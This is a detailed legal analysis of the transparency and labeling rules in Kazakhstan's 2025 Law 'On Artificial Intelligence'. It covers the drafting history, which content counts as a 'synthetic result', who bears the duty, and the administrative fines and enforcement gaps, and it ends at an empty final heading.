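# Transparency duties and labeling of AI-generated content in Kazakhstan's 2025 AI Law

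## How the labeling rule was written, 2024 to November 2025

Kazakhstan's Law "On Artificial Intelligence" (No. 230-VIII, the "AI Law") is a framework statute for developing and using AI. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed it on 17 November 2025, and it came into force on 18 January 2026, as the consultancy EY (2025) had told its clients it would. It is the first such law in Central Asia, according to Asia IP's *Kazakhstan now has an AI law* (2025). Most of its 31 articles cover principles, risk classes, prohibited systems, copyright and a national AI platform. Article 21 covers transparency. Under it, users of AI systems must be told when AI was used to produce goods, works or services, and nobody may distribute "synthetic results" without both a machine-readable label and a label for people.

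Article 1 of the law defines "synthetic results" as images, video, audio, texts or combinations of these that an AI system has created or modified and that simulate a person's appearance, voice or behaviour, or events that did not happen. This wording comes from the unofficial English version in the state legal database, Adilet's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most synthetic results are commonly called "deepfakes".

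### Deepfakes and the two kinds of label

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording in which AI imitates a real person, so that they seem to say or do something they never said or did. Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan moves to fine creators of deepfakes under new AI legislation* gives roughly this definition and adds that people make deepfakes for entertainment as well as for deceit. Senator Serik Shaidarov gave two examples of deceit at a sitting on 23 October 2025, according to the Senate of Kazakhstan's verbatim record, *Қазақстан Республикасы Парламенті Сенатының отырысы* (2025). He said that fraudsters pose as relatives on video calls and ask for urgent money transfers, and that invented clips of well-known people circulate on social networks and messengers.

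A visible warning tells people who see or hear the content that it is AI-generated, through a caption, a symbol in the corner of a picture, or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. The law allows a "visual or other form of warning", so an audible one qualifies. People can understand the warning without special equipment, but anyone can crop it out, and software checking millions of files cannot reliably detect it.

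A machine-readable mark is a label meant for software to read. The two common forms are metadata and watermarks. Metadata are fields stored in the file alongside the picture or sound, where a generator can record that it made the file. They are very easy to add but also easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't keep them and many websites remove them on upload. A watermark is part of the content itself, made through small changes to pixels or sound or, in text, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. People do not notice it, but a matching detector can find it. It tends to survive copying better than metadata, though heavy editing can destroy it. The AI Law's definition of "machine-readable form" covers both techniques, since it includes any form of information that AI systems or other software can read and process automatically.

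A legislator has reason to want both labels, because each covers a weakness of the other. Viewers see the warning as they look at the content. Platforms and investigators can use the mark to sort files in bulk, and platforms can also use it to restore a warning that someone has cropped out. Neither label is much use against a fraudster who removes both or uses a tool that never added them.

### From a speech to a signature

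On 11 December 2024, Tokayev called for a law that would set out principles for the responsible use of AI, along with its ethical aspects, and ensure transparency and openness in its development and use. The Institute of Parliamentarism's comments on the draft laws, *Предложения и рекомендации по проектам Законов Республики Казахстан «Об искусственном интеллекте»*, quote him near the start. Much of the press coverage of his AI agenda that month concerned promoting AI. The Astana Times' *President Tokayev Presents Key Steps for Kazakhstan's Digital Transformation* describes plans for an international AI centre and an AI council, and Tengrinews' *'Bring it to every citizen of Kazakhstan'* (2024) reports that he told the government to speed up adoption.

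Members of parliament, not the government, initiated the bill. It entered the Mazhilis, the lower house, on 5 February 2025, according to Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI*. The deputy Yekaterina Smyshlyaeva published an outline of it.

An early draft exists in two undated copies, a Russian one titled *Об искусственном интеллекте* and a Kazakh one on parliament's website, the Parliament of Kazakhstan's *Жасанды интеллект туралы*. Both the draft and Smyshlyaeva's outline sort AI systems into assistants, semi-autonomous systems and fully autonomous systems, and ban the last group outright. Both also ban real-time remote biometric identification in public places, but the text that the Mazhilis passed in September does not. The draft has 7 chapters and 28 articles, and Astana Hub's *Kazakhstan forms the rules of the game for artificial intelligence* gives the same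 count for the bill that the Mazhilis approved at first reading on 14 May 2025. The draft is therefore very probably the bill that deputies introduced in February, and it may have changed little before the May vote.

By May, the accompanying amendments to the Code of Administrative Offences included liability for failing to label synthetic content. According to Astana Hub's summary of the sitting, the government told deputies that neither the labeling nor the liability was final. Smyshlyaeva said after the vote that fines would at first apply to the owners of services used to make deepfakes.

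The Mazhilis passed the bill, by then 6 chapters and 31 articles long, on 24 September 2025. On 23 October the Senate sent it back with six amendments. Tengrinews' *Senate sends AI law back to Mazhilis for revision* describes two of them: one made it possible to require insurance against harm from AI systems, and the other required owners to prevent damage as well as limit it. Nobody in the Senate debate proposed changing the labeling article, and Article 21 of the signed law matches the September version in substance. The September version of Article 22 described machine-readable forms as a way to record and recognise "legally significant" information. The English version of the signed law has only "information", and the difference may be an amendment or a translator's omission.

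The Mazhilis accepted all the Senate's changes on 29 October (Kupbayeva, *Kazakhstan's Parliament passes Artificial Intelligence law*), and Tokayev signed the law less than three weeks later. Under Article 31, the law took effect sixty calendar days after its first official publication. The official register entry for a companion law (Zanorda, 2025) lists its publication in two national newspapers on 18 November. If the AI Law appeared in the same issues, the sixty days ended on 17 January, which is consistent with the start date of 18 January.

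### The three laws of 17 November

Tokayev signed three connected laws that day. No. 230-VIII is the AI Law itself, which holds the definitions and the transparency article.

No. 231-VIII amends other statutes to fit the AI Law. Senator Bibigul Akkuzhina, who presented the package, said it included common approaches to AI across the economy, a clearer concept of automated data processing, licensing for information-security work, and a duty to indicate that content was made with AI. The package therefore contains a disclosure provision outside Article 21. It also covers matters well beyond AI, including cash registers in retail trade and, according to the president's office, the circulation of unsecured digital assets (Usmanova, 2025, *Kazakhstan tightens rules on digital assets and data protection*).

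No. 232-VIII amends the Code of Administrative Offences. It adds Article 641-1, which sets the penalties for breaches of AI legislation, and revises unrelated offences in trade and housing construction. Its parliamentary file, the Senate of Kazakhstan's *Қазақстан Республикасының Әкімшілік құқық бұзушылық туралы кодексіне өзгерістер мен толықтырулар енгізу туралы* (2025), lists resolutions on the same three dates: 24 September, 23 October and 29 October.

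### What changed between the draft and the September text

The draft dealt with disclosure in Article 22. *Об искусственном интеллекте*, the version passed by the Mazhilis (the lower house), moved it to Article 21 and rewrote most of it. The table compares the two, along with the Article 1 definitions each depends on.

| Point | Early draft | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Synthetic results of a generative AI system that "may mislead" users | All synthetic results in distribution |
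| What the rule demands | A clear, accessible and unambiguous warning | A machine-readable mark and a visible warning, as a condition of distribution |
| Central definition | "Generative AI system" | "Synthetic results" |
| Who is a "user" | A person who uses an AI system or its results | A person who uses an AI system for a function or task |

The draft's duty depended on whether content "may mislead" an audience, so the maker of a video tool could have argued that its cartoonish clips of politicians fooled nobody and needed no warning. The September text requires labels on all content within the definition, whether or not it deceives anyone.

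Although the rule grew in other respects, the definition added a new limit by requiring imitation of a person or of events that never took place. Wrong medical advice written by a chatbot, for example, could mislead a reader, and the draft could have been read to cover it. But the advice imitates nobody and depicts no event, so it probably falls outside the labeling rule under the September wording.

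Making distribution conditional on labels changed the type of rule as well as its strictness. Under the draft, an owner who gave no warning had failed to inform people, but the content could still be lawfully circulated. The September text makes circulating unlabeled content a breach in itself. Many people who don't run AI systems also distribute content, yet both versions place responsibility for informing users about synthetic results on the system's owner or its holder, who possesses the system but may not own it.

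The old definition was close to circular. It defined a generative AI system as one that generates synthetic results, which the draft explained only through examples such as altered voices and faces and "changing reality". The new definition describes the output instead of the type of system, so a court or an inspector can start from the file itself without asking what kind of software made it.

The narrower definition of "user" may be the most important change. In the draft, anyone who used an AI system's output counted as a user, which could reasonably include someone watching a synthetic video. The September definition covers only people who operate a system for some function or task. Article 21 still requires a warning that "the user" can perceive, but the person a deepfake is meant to fool usually hasn't operated the system. The change also narrows Article 7, which in the draft gave every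 individual subject to automated decisions the right to information about them, and in September gave that right only to users.

A smaller edit changed the notice required for goods. The draft required it for goods that contain AI components, such as a smart speaker. The September text requires it for goods produced with AI, which could cover a T-shirt printed with an AI-generated design but might not cover the speaker.

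### The Institute of Parliamentarism's objections

The Institute of Parliamentarism commented on the early draft in a paper that quotes the draft at length. The paper is undated, but it must have been written after the December 2024 speech it quotes, and it uses the title that the Code of Administrative Offences bill had before 24 September 2025.

The Institute objected to two expressions in the definition underlying the disclosure article. It argued that "synthetic" was redundant and vague because generative systems also produce modified and augmented data, and that deleting the word would make the definition more general and closer to international practice. It found "changing reality" unclear because the phrase could mean either physically altering objects or building digital models that people take for real. The Institute proposed deleting both expressions and redrafted Article 22 to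 match, keeping the phrase "may mislead".

The drafters took roughly half of this advice. They replaced "changing reality" with a much more precise phrase about events that did not actually happen. They kept "synthetic" and made it the central term of the rule, but defined it in a way that answers the charge of vagueness. They also removed the limit to misleading content, which the Institute had accepted.

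Two of the Institute's other remarks are relevant to who must label. First, it could find no difference between the rights and duties of owners and those of holders, and asked the drafters to distinguish them or delete one. The signed law still names both without defining either. Second, it pointed out that people in Kazakhstan freely use foreign AI platforms, which a national law does not reach. It suggested making anyone who uses, deploys or distributes a foreign system in Kazakhstan responsible for the results where these significantly affect local users, but the signed law contains no such clause.

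### The reasons lawmakers gave

Deepfakes were the clearest motive. Smyshlyaeva told senators on 23 October that the working group had argued about them at length and that they were one of the reasons for regulating the technology. Dmitry Mun, vice-minister at the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, defended the law against complaints from the tech industry that it was too restrictive. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Passes Law on Artificial Intelligence Introducing Liability for Deepfakes* reports him saying that the law was meant to help AI develop while regulating risks that were already apparent.

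Mun explained little about the labels. Asked in the Senate how the state would stop deepfakes, he answered that mandatory labeling would keep people from reusing content to create them, then moved on to telephone fraud and SIM card imports. At best, a label helps people recognise a copied face or voice; it does not prevent the copying. The Senate's chair, Maulen Ashimbayev, brought him back to the question and said that people are behind such fakes and that the law must hold them to account for fraud, blackmail or illegal collection of money.

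Smyshlyaeva came closer to a real argument for labeling when she explained why the package created no criminal offence. She said that changing the Criminal Code requires a separate bill, and that existing tools struggle to detect well-made deepfakes automatically unless somebody complains. The second point is a good reason to have generators mark their output at the source. It also suggests that enforcement will be difficult, because an inspector looking for *unlabeled* deepfakes depends on the same weak tools.

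The only explanation in the Senate of Kazakhstan record for why a mark should be machine-readable concerns copyright. The AI Law lets authors forbid the use of their works for training AI models if they do so in machine-readable form. Smyshlyaeva said that AI systems read millions of pieces of data, so compliance had to be checked automatically because no human could do it. The same reasoning applies to deepfakes on a large platform. Machine-readable forms are absent from the early draft but appear in several provisions of the September text, including the labeling rule, the authors' ban and a requirement to identify who compiled a training data set. The idea may well have entered the bill through copyright and then been applied to labeling, but no speaker said so. Tengrinews' report on the September vote, *ChatGPT under control*, mentions only a "human-readable" label for deepfakes.

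Nobody at the October sitting explained why the phrase "may mislead" had been removed, or why people who only see or hear an AI system's output no longer counted as its users.

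## What the law has required since January 2026, and of whom

Article 21 sets out the disclosure rules that came into force on 18 January 2026 in five short paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires that users be told about AI in goods, works and services. Paragraph 2 covers the two labels for synthetic results, and paragraph 3 makes system owners or holders responsible for informing users about such results. Paragraph 4 leaves decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data to the personal data legislation. Paragraph 5 makes owners and holders responsible for ensuring that their systems' output complies with Kazakh law.

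Parliament had changed none of this by August 2026. The Russian text on Adilet marks amendments to other parts of the AI Law, at Articles 1(5), 13, 17, 20 and 28, made by a statute of 24 June 2026. That statute is very probably the package on digitalisation, personal data and road traffic described in Baker McKenzie's *Kazakhstan new amendments to personal data legislation* (2026). All five provisions use the older terms "informatization" or "information systems", so the amendments may simply align their wording with the Republic of Kazakhstan's Digital Code (2026), a general statute on digital technology that took effect on 12 July, according to Moore Kazakhstan's *Digital Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan*.

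### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Paragraph 1 does not specify who must inform users, when, or in what form. EY took it to mean that companies should tell people when they are talking to an AI or getting a service that AI helped to produce. The part about services follows the text closely, but the part about interaction goes further than the text and holds only in some settings.

Paragraph 1 applies when a customer asks a company's chatbot a question, because the company is providing a service with AI and the customer is using the system for a task. It probably doesn't cover a bot that posts political comments under news articles, because the bot provides no service to the people who reply to it and they aren't using it for a task. Even for the customer-service chatbot, a sentence in the user agreement might be enough, since Article 15 only requires owners and holders to let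 users read that agreement before they start.

The best argument for EY's reading comes from Article 16, which gives users the right to refuse to interact with an AI system unless a law makes the interaction compulsory. People can't refuse an AI they have mistaken for a human, so the right is of little use without a notice at the start of the conversation. A court could well accept EY's reading of paragraph 1 for that reason. The right is weak in any case. The law doesn't oblige a company to offer a human instead, so a customer who refuses the chatbot may have to go without the service.

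Article 7 also entitles users to full information about a system's characteristics and limitations. If the system makes decisions about them, they may also learn how the automated processing works, what its consequences are, and how to object. Article 16 adds explanations of results that affect their rights or interests, and information about the data behind a decision. The user agreement, which the owner normally writes, partly determines how users get the explanations and how much they learn about the data. EY's summary also mentions confirmation that a neural network generated a piece of content, but Article 16 contains no general right of that kind, since its explanations concern results that affect the user.

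These rights belong to users, which leaves out many people whom AI affects, such as a loan applicant whose file goes through a bank's scoring system. Law No. 231-VIII, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), gives such people some protection by adding Article 19-1 to the personal data law. The article covers anyone whose data a company processes. Article 19-1 prohibits automated processing that creates, changes or ends a person's rights, unless the person has consented or a law allows it. The company must explain the procedure and its possible consequences, and must consider any objection within three working days.

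Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), lawyers at the Kazakh firm AEQUITAS, write in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* that companies with chatbots must now expressly tell clients about automated processing of their personal data and their right to object. This advice is sound for a chatbot that processes client data without staff involvement, but the duty comes mainly from Article 19-1. Article 43 of the Digital Code also gives people subject to fully automated decisions the right to learn that an algorithmic system was involved, to get an explanation of the key factors, and to ask for a review by a human specialist. These rights apply only in the cases and manner that other legislation prescribes.

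### Which content needs a label

Some summaries describe a much wider labeling rule than the law contains. According to Unicase's *Kazakhstan's First Artificial Intelligence Law to Take Effect on 18 January 2026*, any image, video, audio recording or text created or modified with AI must carry both labels. EY similarly lists "generated content" beside deepfakes. Both omit part of the definition in Article 1(4), which requires the content to imitate a person or an invented event. In the Russian text, the participle for "imitating" is plural and refers to the whole list of formats, so this requirement applies to texts and images as much as to video.

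The table applies the definition to some common kinds of content.

| AI-made or AI-altered content | Label needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice reading a speech | Yes | It imitates a person's voice |
| A realistic video of a flood that never happened | Yes | It imitates an event that did not occur |
| A portrait photograph retouched with AI | Arguably | AI modified an image of a person, and the law has no exemption for small edits |
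| A realistic face that belongs to nobody | Unclear | "An individual" may mean a real person or any human being |
| A short story | Yes, if read literally | It describes invented events |
| A summary of a real meeting | No, if accurate | The events took place |
| A wallpaper pattern | No | It shows no person and no event |

The short story is an awkward case because Article 21 has no exception for satire or art. A comedian's AI sketch about a minister needs the same mark and warning as a fraudster's video, whereas Article 50 of the EU AI Act has lighter terms for evidently artistic or satirical work. One could argue that a story everyone recognises as fiction isn't covered, because it isn't presented as a real event and so isn't "imitating" anything. But that reading brings back much of the "may mislead" test that the drafters removed in 2025.

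If the system invents a remark in the meeting summary, the summary describes something that did not happen and arguably becomes a synthetic result without anyone noticing. Owners can't predict which outputs will contain such errors, so a cautious company might label everything, as Unicase's summary implies it must. Khamidullina and Greshnikov recommend labeling AI-generated content as a precaution against misleading users. That is reasonable business advice, but the law doesn't require it for all content.

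Ismet's *Kazakhstan Introduces Mandatory Labeling for AI-Generated Content* (2026), an explainer from the week the law took effect, notes that the law sets no single format for the visible warning. Paragraph 2 requires only that users be able to perceive the warning and that nobody use methods that make this harder. A pale caption on a white background, or one that appears for a single frame, would presumably break these rules.

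### When the viewer is not a "user"

Article 1(7) counts only people who operate an AI system as users, so someone who only watches a deepfake is not a user. Read literally, paragraph 2 therefore requires a warning that the clip's maker can perceive, although the maker already knows the clip is fake. A face-swapping app could show "AI-generated" on its editing screen but export an unlabeled file, and its owner could argue that every user had been informed.

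There is an answer to this argument in paragraph 2, which makes the warning a condition of distribution and requires it to accompany the content. That makes little sense unless the warning reaches the people who receive the content, so a court would probably give "user" its everyday meaning there. Paragraph 3 is harder to read this way because it mentions neither distribution nor recipients. The app's owner could accept that the clip needs a warning when it circulates but still deny responsibility for informing people who never opened the app.

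The definition also excludes viewers from the rights in Article 16, so someone who suspects that a clip is fake has no right under that article to ask the tool's owner how the clip was made.

### Who has to comply

**Owners and holders.** Paragraph 3 expressly makes only owners and holders responsible, and the boundary between them is unclear. In its comments on the draft, the Institute of Parliamentarism noted that Article 188 of the Civil Code gives an owner the rights to possess, use and dispose of property. It reasoned that a holder has actual possession but need not own the thing, and asked whether a holder could modify an AI system or sublet it. Article 15 of the signed law still has a single list of rights and duties for both. If a studio rents a video generator from a software firm, paragraph 3 does not settle which of the two must act, or whether one party's compliance excuses the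 other.

Khamidullina and Greshnikov object that the law doesn't define developers, distributors or integrators (firms that build a supplier's AI into a client's product). They say it doesn't clearly distinguish between international suppliers such as OpenAI, local integrators and Kazakh owners. They still expect developers to be liable under Article 8, which divides responsibility among everyone involved in creating and operating a system, according to their role.

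That general rule is a poor substitute for a labeling duty. The developer is often best placed to build a watermark into a model's output, yet paragraph 3 covers a developer only if it also owns or holds the system. Article 1 defines a "model" as a software product that performs specialised tasks and a "system" as something that runs on one or more models. A company can therefore own a chatbot system, and so fall under paragraph 3, without owning the model inside it.

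Law No. 231-VIII gives sellers and media outlets separate duties. Under the new Article 27(6) of the consumer protection law, a seller, manufacturer or contractor must inform consumers about the possible risks and safe use of goods, works and services that contain AI components or that an AI system produces or provides. This information must appear in the accompanying documents, on the packaging or label, or wherever is customary for that kind of product. The duty applies to buyers who are not "users", and it covers smart speakers, which the final wording of Article 21 may not cover. But it concerns risk and safety, so a seller could explain how to use a product safely without saying how much AI contributed to making it.

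The same statute amends the media law so that outlets may distribute AI-made products only if they provide the information the AI Law requires. Unlike Article 21, the amendment places a condition directly on a known group of distributors. The amendment refers to everything made with AI, but the AI Law requires labels only for synthetic results, so an AI-written report on exchange rates probably needs no label.

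**People who share content.** According to Ismet, the owners of AI systems are responsible for missing labels, not individuals who create content with popular AI tools, and the risk to ordinary users is minimal. That fits paragraph 3, and the fine for failing to inform users also applies only to owners and holders. But this doesn't make unlabeled sharing lawful, because paragraph 2 doesn't exempt private individuals. An official might also invoke Article 16, which requires users to follow established rules when using an AI system. This could apply to someone who made and posted a clip, but hardly to friends who forwarded it.

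Article 21 doesn't mention online platforms, and the 2023 law on online platforms and online advertising does little to fill the gap. AEQUITAS's *Law on Online Platforms and Online Advertising* (2023) lists the main duties. Platforms that average more than 100,000 daily users must appoint a representative to deal with the authorities. Platform owners must answer complaints within 24 calendar days, and users can ask them to delete false information, including material that misrepresents people or events. The law also bans posting fake news, according to TASS's *President of Kazakhstan approves online platforms bill*.

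A deceptive deepfake fits that description of false information, so its target may have better prospects with a complaint under the 2023 law than under the AI Law. But the duties that AEQUITAS lists do not include checking uploads for AI marks, preserving metadata or restoring removed warnings, although they do include labeling advertising.

Proposed amendments would give the state more power over platforms. Tengrinews.kz's *Kazakhstan to introduce a procedure for blocking social networks* describes a plan to restrict access to platforms that ignore official orders. The law firm SOLIS Partners reviewed a draft that was open for public comment until 29 December 2025. Its review mentions compulsory local offices for large platforms and tighter rules on using people's images without consent, but no AI labeling duty.

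Article 1 of the Digital Code gives foreign companies involved in creating, circulating or using digital data and digital objects in Kazakhstan the same obligations as Kazakh ones, unless the constitution, another law or a ratified treaty provides otherwise. It also defines the digital environment regardless of where its components are located. These provisions weaken the legal side of the Institute of Parliamentarism's earlier objection that a national law does not reach foreign AI platforms.

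A foreign company that serves Kazakh customers from servers abroad could still dispute that it does any of this "in the territory" of Kazakhstan. The Institute's practical worry also remains, because even if the law applies to such a company, the authorities may have no office to inspect or assets to collect from. The Institute's proposed clause on local users and distributors would have avoided the difficulty.

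### Three cases

#### A bank's chatbot built on a foreign model

A Kazakh bank might put a chatbot on its website to answer questions and process loan applications, using a language model rented from an American company. The American company owns the model, but the bank most likely owns the chatbot system, or at least holds it, so the duties in Article 21 fall on the bank. It must tell customers that the service uses AI, and because they have a right to refuse, it should tell them at the start of the chat.

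The chatbot's ordinary written answers need no label because they don't imitate a particular person or event. A label could be needed if the bank gives the chatbot a human name, a portrait and a lifelike voice, because the chatbot would then arguably imitate a person's appearance, voice or behaviour.

If the system rejects loan applications without human involvement, Article 19-1 of the personal data law requires the applicant's consent or another legal basis. Khamidullina and Greshnikov think liability for a similar refusal based on faulty or discriminatory data might be divided between the lender as owner and the supplier as developer, depending on how the model was trained and whether the lender could check it. One of their examples of an owner's fault is using a consumer chatbot to score creditworthiness. The lender and supplier could agree by contract to share such losses, but the lender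 would still be responsible under paragraph 3.

#### A shop's AI-written product description

A shop asks a public chatbot to describe an ordinary kettle and posts the text in its online catalogue. An accurate description doesn't imitate a person or event, so the labeling rule doesn't apply. Paragraph 1 probably doesn't either, because the kettle was not made with AI and shoppers who read the description are not using an AI system. The seller's duty under consumer law applies only if the product contains AI or was made with it, so it doesn't apply here. Under Unicase's broader reading, the description would need both labels.

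The answer changes if the shop uses AI to generate a picture of a woman pouring tea from the kettle, because the picture imitates a person's appearance. This assumes that "an individual" includes invented people. An AI-written customer review more clearly needs both labels, because it describes a purchase that never took place. Even with the labels, it could still breach the ordinary rules against deceiving consumers.

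#### A cloned voice of a politician

If a man uses an online tool to clone a politician's voice and posts a recording of a speech the politician never gave, the recording is plainly a synthetic result. Distributing it without both labels is unlawful, even if he meant it as a joke. But the owner or holder of the tool, which may be a foreign company, is responsible for informing users. If the tool added both labels and the man cut out the spoken warning, the company has a good defence, and Article 21 doesn't clearly make him responsible.

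If he instead downloads an open model and runs the cloning software on his own computer, he possesses the system. That probably makes him its holder as well as its user, and paragraph 3 then applies to him directly. The law may therefore place a heavier duty on a hobbyist with his own copy than on someone who makes the same recording through a website.

Adding both labels would not by itself make the recording lawful. Paragraph 2 sets a minimum condition for distribution, while Article 11 separately requires AI output to comply with the rest of Kazakh law, including the rules on personal data and false information. In the Forbes.kz article *Когда Канье Уэст поет «Седую ночь»* ("When Kanye West Sings 'Sedaya Noch'"), the lawyer Shyngys Temir (2026) similarly argues that marking a track as an "AI song" is not enough to make the use of someone's voice lawful.

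## Fines, supervision and enforcement during 2026

Article 21 of the AI Law sets no penalties. Article 30 leaves liability for breaches to other laws, chiefly the Code of Administrative Offences, to which Law No. 232-VIII added Article 641-1. Article 641-1 contains only two offences, although its title, as reported by Ulitin in *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*, is broad enough to cover any breach of AI legislation.

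### Two offences, one scale of fines

EY describes the offences in the most detail:

- The disclosure offence is an owner's or holder's failure to inform users about synthetic results that may mislead them.
- The risk-management offence is an owner's or holder's failure to manage the risks of a high-risk AI system, where this harms people's health or well-being, creates or spreads prohibited or false information, leads to discrimination or human rights violations, or does other harm. It applies only if the conduct isn't a crime.

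EY paraphrases the article instead of quoting it, and the Code's exact words could change the finer points of how each offence applies.

Ordinary users very probably face no fine under Article 641-1 unless they also own or hold the AI system, as a hobbyist does when running cloning software on his own computer. Paragraph 3 of Article 21 places the duty to inform on owners and holders, and EY names only them for both offences. The Institute of Parliamentarism quoted the risk-management offence from the draft, which also named only owners and holders. Ulitin is therefore probably mistaken in writing that the fines for non-disclosure apply to "owners or users".

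Both offences carry the same fines. Kazakhstan sets fines in monthly calculation indices (MCI), a unit worth 4,325 tenge in 2026.

| Offender | First offence | Repeat within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 15 MCI (64,875 tenge) | 30 MCI (129,750 tenge) |
| Small business or non-profit | 20 MCI (86,500 tenge) | 50 MCI (216,250 tenge) |
| Medium-sized business | 30 MCI (129,750 tenge) | 70 MCI (302,750 tenge) |
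| Large business | 100 MCI (432,500 tenge) | 200 MCI (865,000 tenge) |

Fines range from $127.50 for an individual's first offence to $1,700 for a large company's repeat offence, by EY's conversion. A large company that fails to warn customers about a cloned voice faces the same fine as one whose badly managed high-risk system injures people.

QazMonitor's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Lack of AI Content Labeling* (2026) reports that, after repeated breaches, the authorities may also suspend or ban a large company's AI systems. This would be a heavier sanction, since a suspension could cost a large company far more than 865,000 tenge. Neither EY nor Ulitin mentions it. The report could be correct, because the Code allows penalties besides fines, such as confiscation and the suspension of permits, as gov.kz's *Administrative offence* explains. But QazMonitor may also have misread Article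 18 of the AI Law, which requires owners and holders to take immediate measures, including shutting a system down, if they find a risk that it has prohibited functions.

The risk-management offence probably doesn't apply to most deepfake tools, even though it mentions false information. In the draft it covered systems of any risk class, but according to EY's summary it covers only high-risk ones. Article 17 defines the classes by what would happen if a system broke down or stopped working, and the owner or holder chooses the class. A face-swapping app is minimal-risk by that test, however much damage its clips do, because an outage would have little effect beyond depriving its customers of some entertainment.

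The Institute asked the drafters to replace "prohibited information" in this offence with "false information". It argued that prohibited information, such as state secrets, can be true, and that the danger of AI lies more in distorted facts. EY's summary mentions both kinds, so the drafters seem to have added the new term and kept the old one. Because the offence covers only high-risk systems, the addition does little about deepfakes.

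### Breaches that carry no fine

According to gov.kz's summary of Article 25 of the Code, an act is an administrative offence only if the Code provides liability for it. The disclosure offence in Article 641-1 covers only some breaches of the duties in Article 21 of the AI Law. Other breaches are unlawful but carry no fine under Article 641-1.

A missing machine-readable mark is the clearest example. If the owner of a video generator puts a legible caption on every clip but adds no machine-readable mark, paragraph 2 of Article 21 forbids anyone to distribute those clips. The disclosure offence doesn't apply, though, because the owner has informed everyone who watches them. QazMonitor reported on 14 January 2026, four days before the law took effect, that failure to use machine-readable labels was punishable by fines. If EY's summary is right, that is true only when the visible warning is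 also missing, so there is no fine for omitting only the label that platforms would need to sort files in bulk.

Companies also do not risk a fine under Article 641-1 for failing to disclose the use of AI in most goods and services. The disclosure offence concerns synthetic results, and neither a T-shirt with an AI-generated abstract pattern nor a delivery service that plans its routes with AI contains any. Any penalty would have to come from another area of law, such as consumer protection.

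The disclosure offence also doesn't cover people who distribute content without owning or holding the system that made it. Someone who downloads a properly labeled deepfake, crops out the caption and reposts it breaks paragraph 2 but doesn't commit this offence. The tool's owner doesn't commit it either, because the owner supplied the warning.

Deputies removed the phrase "may mislead" from the labeling duty in September 2025, but EY's account of the offence includes it, so an owner could leave both labels off an obvious caricature without being fined. This may be a sensible compromise, since it keeps the duty simple and limits fines to harmful cases. But nobody in the Senate debate presented it that way, and the phrase may equally be a leftover from the early draft.

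The word "users" is a bigger problem. If it has the same narrow meaning as in the AI Law, which excludes people who only watch a clip, the disclosure offence does not cover the deepfakes that led lawmakers to regulate. It would work better against a bank that puts customers on a video call with a lifelike AI adviser, because those customers are using the system and may well mistake the adviser for a human. However, Article 1 of the AI Law defines terms "used in this Law" (Adilet's translation), and the Code is a separate statute. A court could therefore give "users" its everyday meaning in the Code and include viewers, though an owner facing a fine would have a respectable argument against that reading.

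Breaches that carry no fine can still lead to civil claims. Article 24 of the AI Law refers claims for damage to the Civil Code, and Khamidullina and Greshnikov explain that a claimant must prove an unlawful act, fault and a direct causal link. They think a particular programmer's or owner's fault is virtually impossible to prove when harm results from multi-layered machine learning. A claim over an unlabeled deepfake is simpler in this respect, because Article 21 makes distributing it unlawful and leaving off the warning is an ordinary omission that can be proved without examining how the neural network works. Causation would be harder to prove, since a man whose reputation suffered from a fake recording would have to show that a warning would have prevented the harm.

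### What counts as a machine-readable mark

Article 22 requires machine-readable forms to ensure "unambiguous and automatic recognition" by AI systems and other data-processing tools. It requires the ministry to determine the procedure for developing, using and distributing these forms, but does not specify a file format, metadata standard or type of watermark. It is unconfirmed whether the ministry has adopted that procedure or chosen a technical standard.

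The labeling duty doesn't depend on the procedure, because nothing in Article 21 postpones it until the ministry has acted. Without a standard, companies have to judge for themselves which marks are good enough. A metadata field that any program can open probably passes the test in Article 22. A watermark that only its maker's detector can find is more doubtful, since other companies' software can't recognise it. A company could therefore choose metadata because it is legally safer, even though it is less durable.

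The ministry also has to write rules for things as different as an author's ban on AI training and a deepfake label. Article 22 uses the phrase "the relevant conditions" for what must be recognised, which suits the ban better because a ban sets a condition for using a work, while a label only states where a file came from. A procedure written mainly for copyright could leave the makers of video tools no better informed than they are now.

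### Who supervises, and how a case could begin

Article 13 gives the ministry control and supervisory functions in the field of AI. But the AI Law doesn't specify how the ministry should conduct inspections, who may draw up the report that opens an offence case, or who decides the case. The procedural articles of the Code govern those matters. The ministry's general powers make it the body most likely to notice a breach, but they don't show that its officials may impose the fine.

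The Digital Code didn't fill this gap. The Republic of Kazakhstan (2026) adapted the Code of Administrative Offences to the new digital legislation through Law No. 257-VIII of 9 January. That law updates terms, for example replacing "information system" with "digital system", and rewords Article 641 on digitalisation and cybersecurity. It doesn't mention Article 641-1, so it left the two offences and their fines unchanged. The June 2026 amendments to the AI Law didn't amend Article 22 either.

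Law No. 257-VIII made one change that could later matter for labels. Besides offences recorded by automatic cameras, Article 31 of the Code now covers offences that officials detect by processing data through a digital system connected to the state's register of administrative cases. In such cases the authorities can send an order to pay without first drawing up an ordinary report. They have ten days from detection to send it, and anyone who pays within seven days of receiving it owes only half the fine. For a large company's first offence under Article 641-1, half the fine would be 216,250 tenge.

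In principle, the ministry could connect a deepfake detector to the register and fine owners this way, though nothing in the law mentions AI content. This would be hard in practice, because a scanner that finds no mark in a file can't distinguish an unlabeled fake from an ordinary recording. Even a perfect detector couldn't determine whether a clip "may mislead" anyone. For now, cases seem much more likely to start with a complaint from a person who recognises their own face or voice.

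Companies have fewer defences than individuals. According to gov.kz's summary of Article 25, an individual commits an offence only through intent or negligence, but for a legal entity the definition requires only a wrongful act or omission. A company might therefore be liable even if a software fault removed its captions.

The ministry cannot introduce a fine for a missing mark by order. Lawmakers would have to amend the Code, and Article 1 of the Code, as worded by Law No. 257-VIII, generally requires such amendments to be made in a law that changes no other legislation. This is probably why the November 2025 fines came in a separate law.

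### Cases in 2026, and other laws against deepfakes

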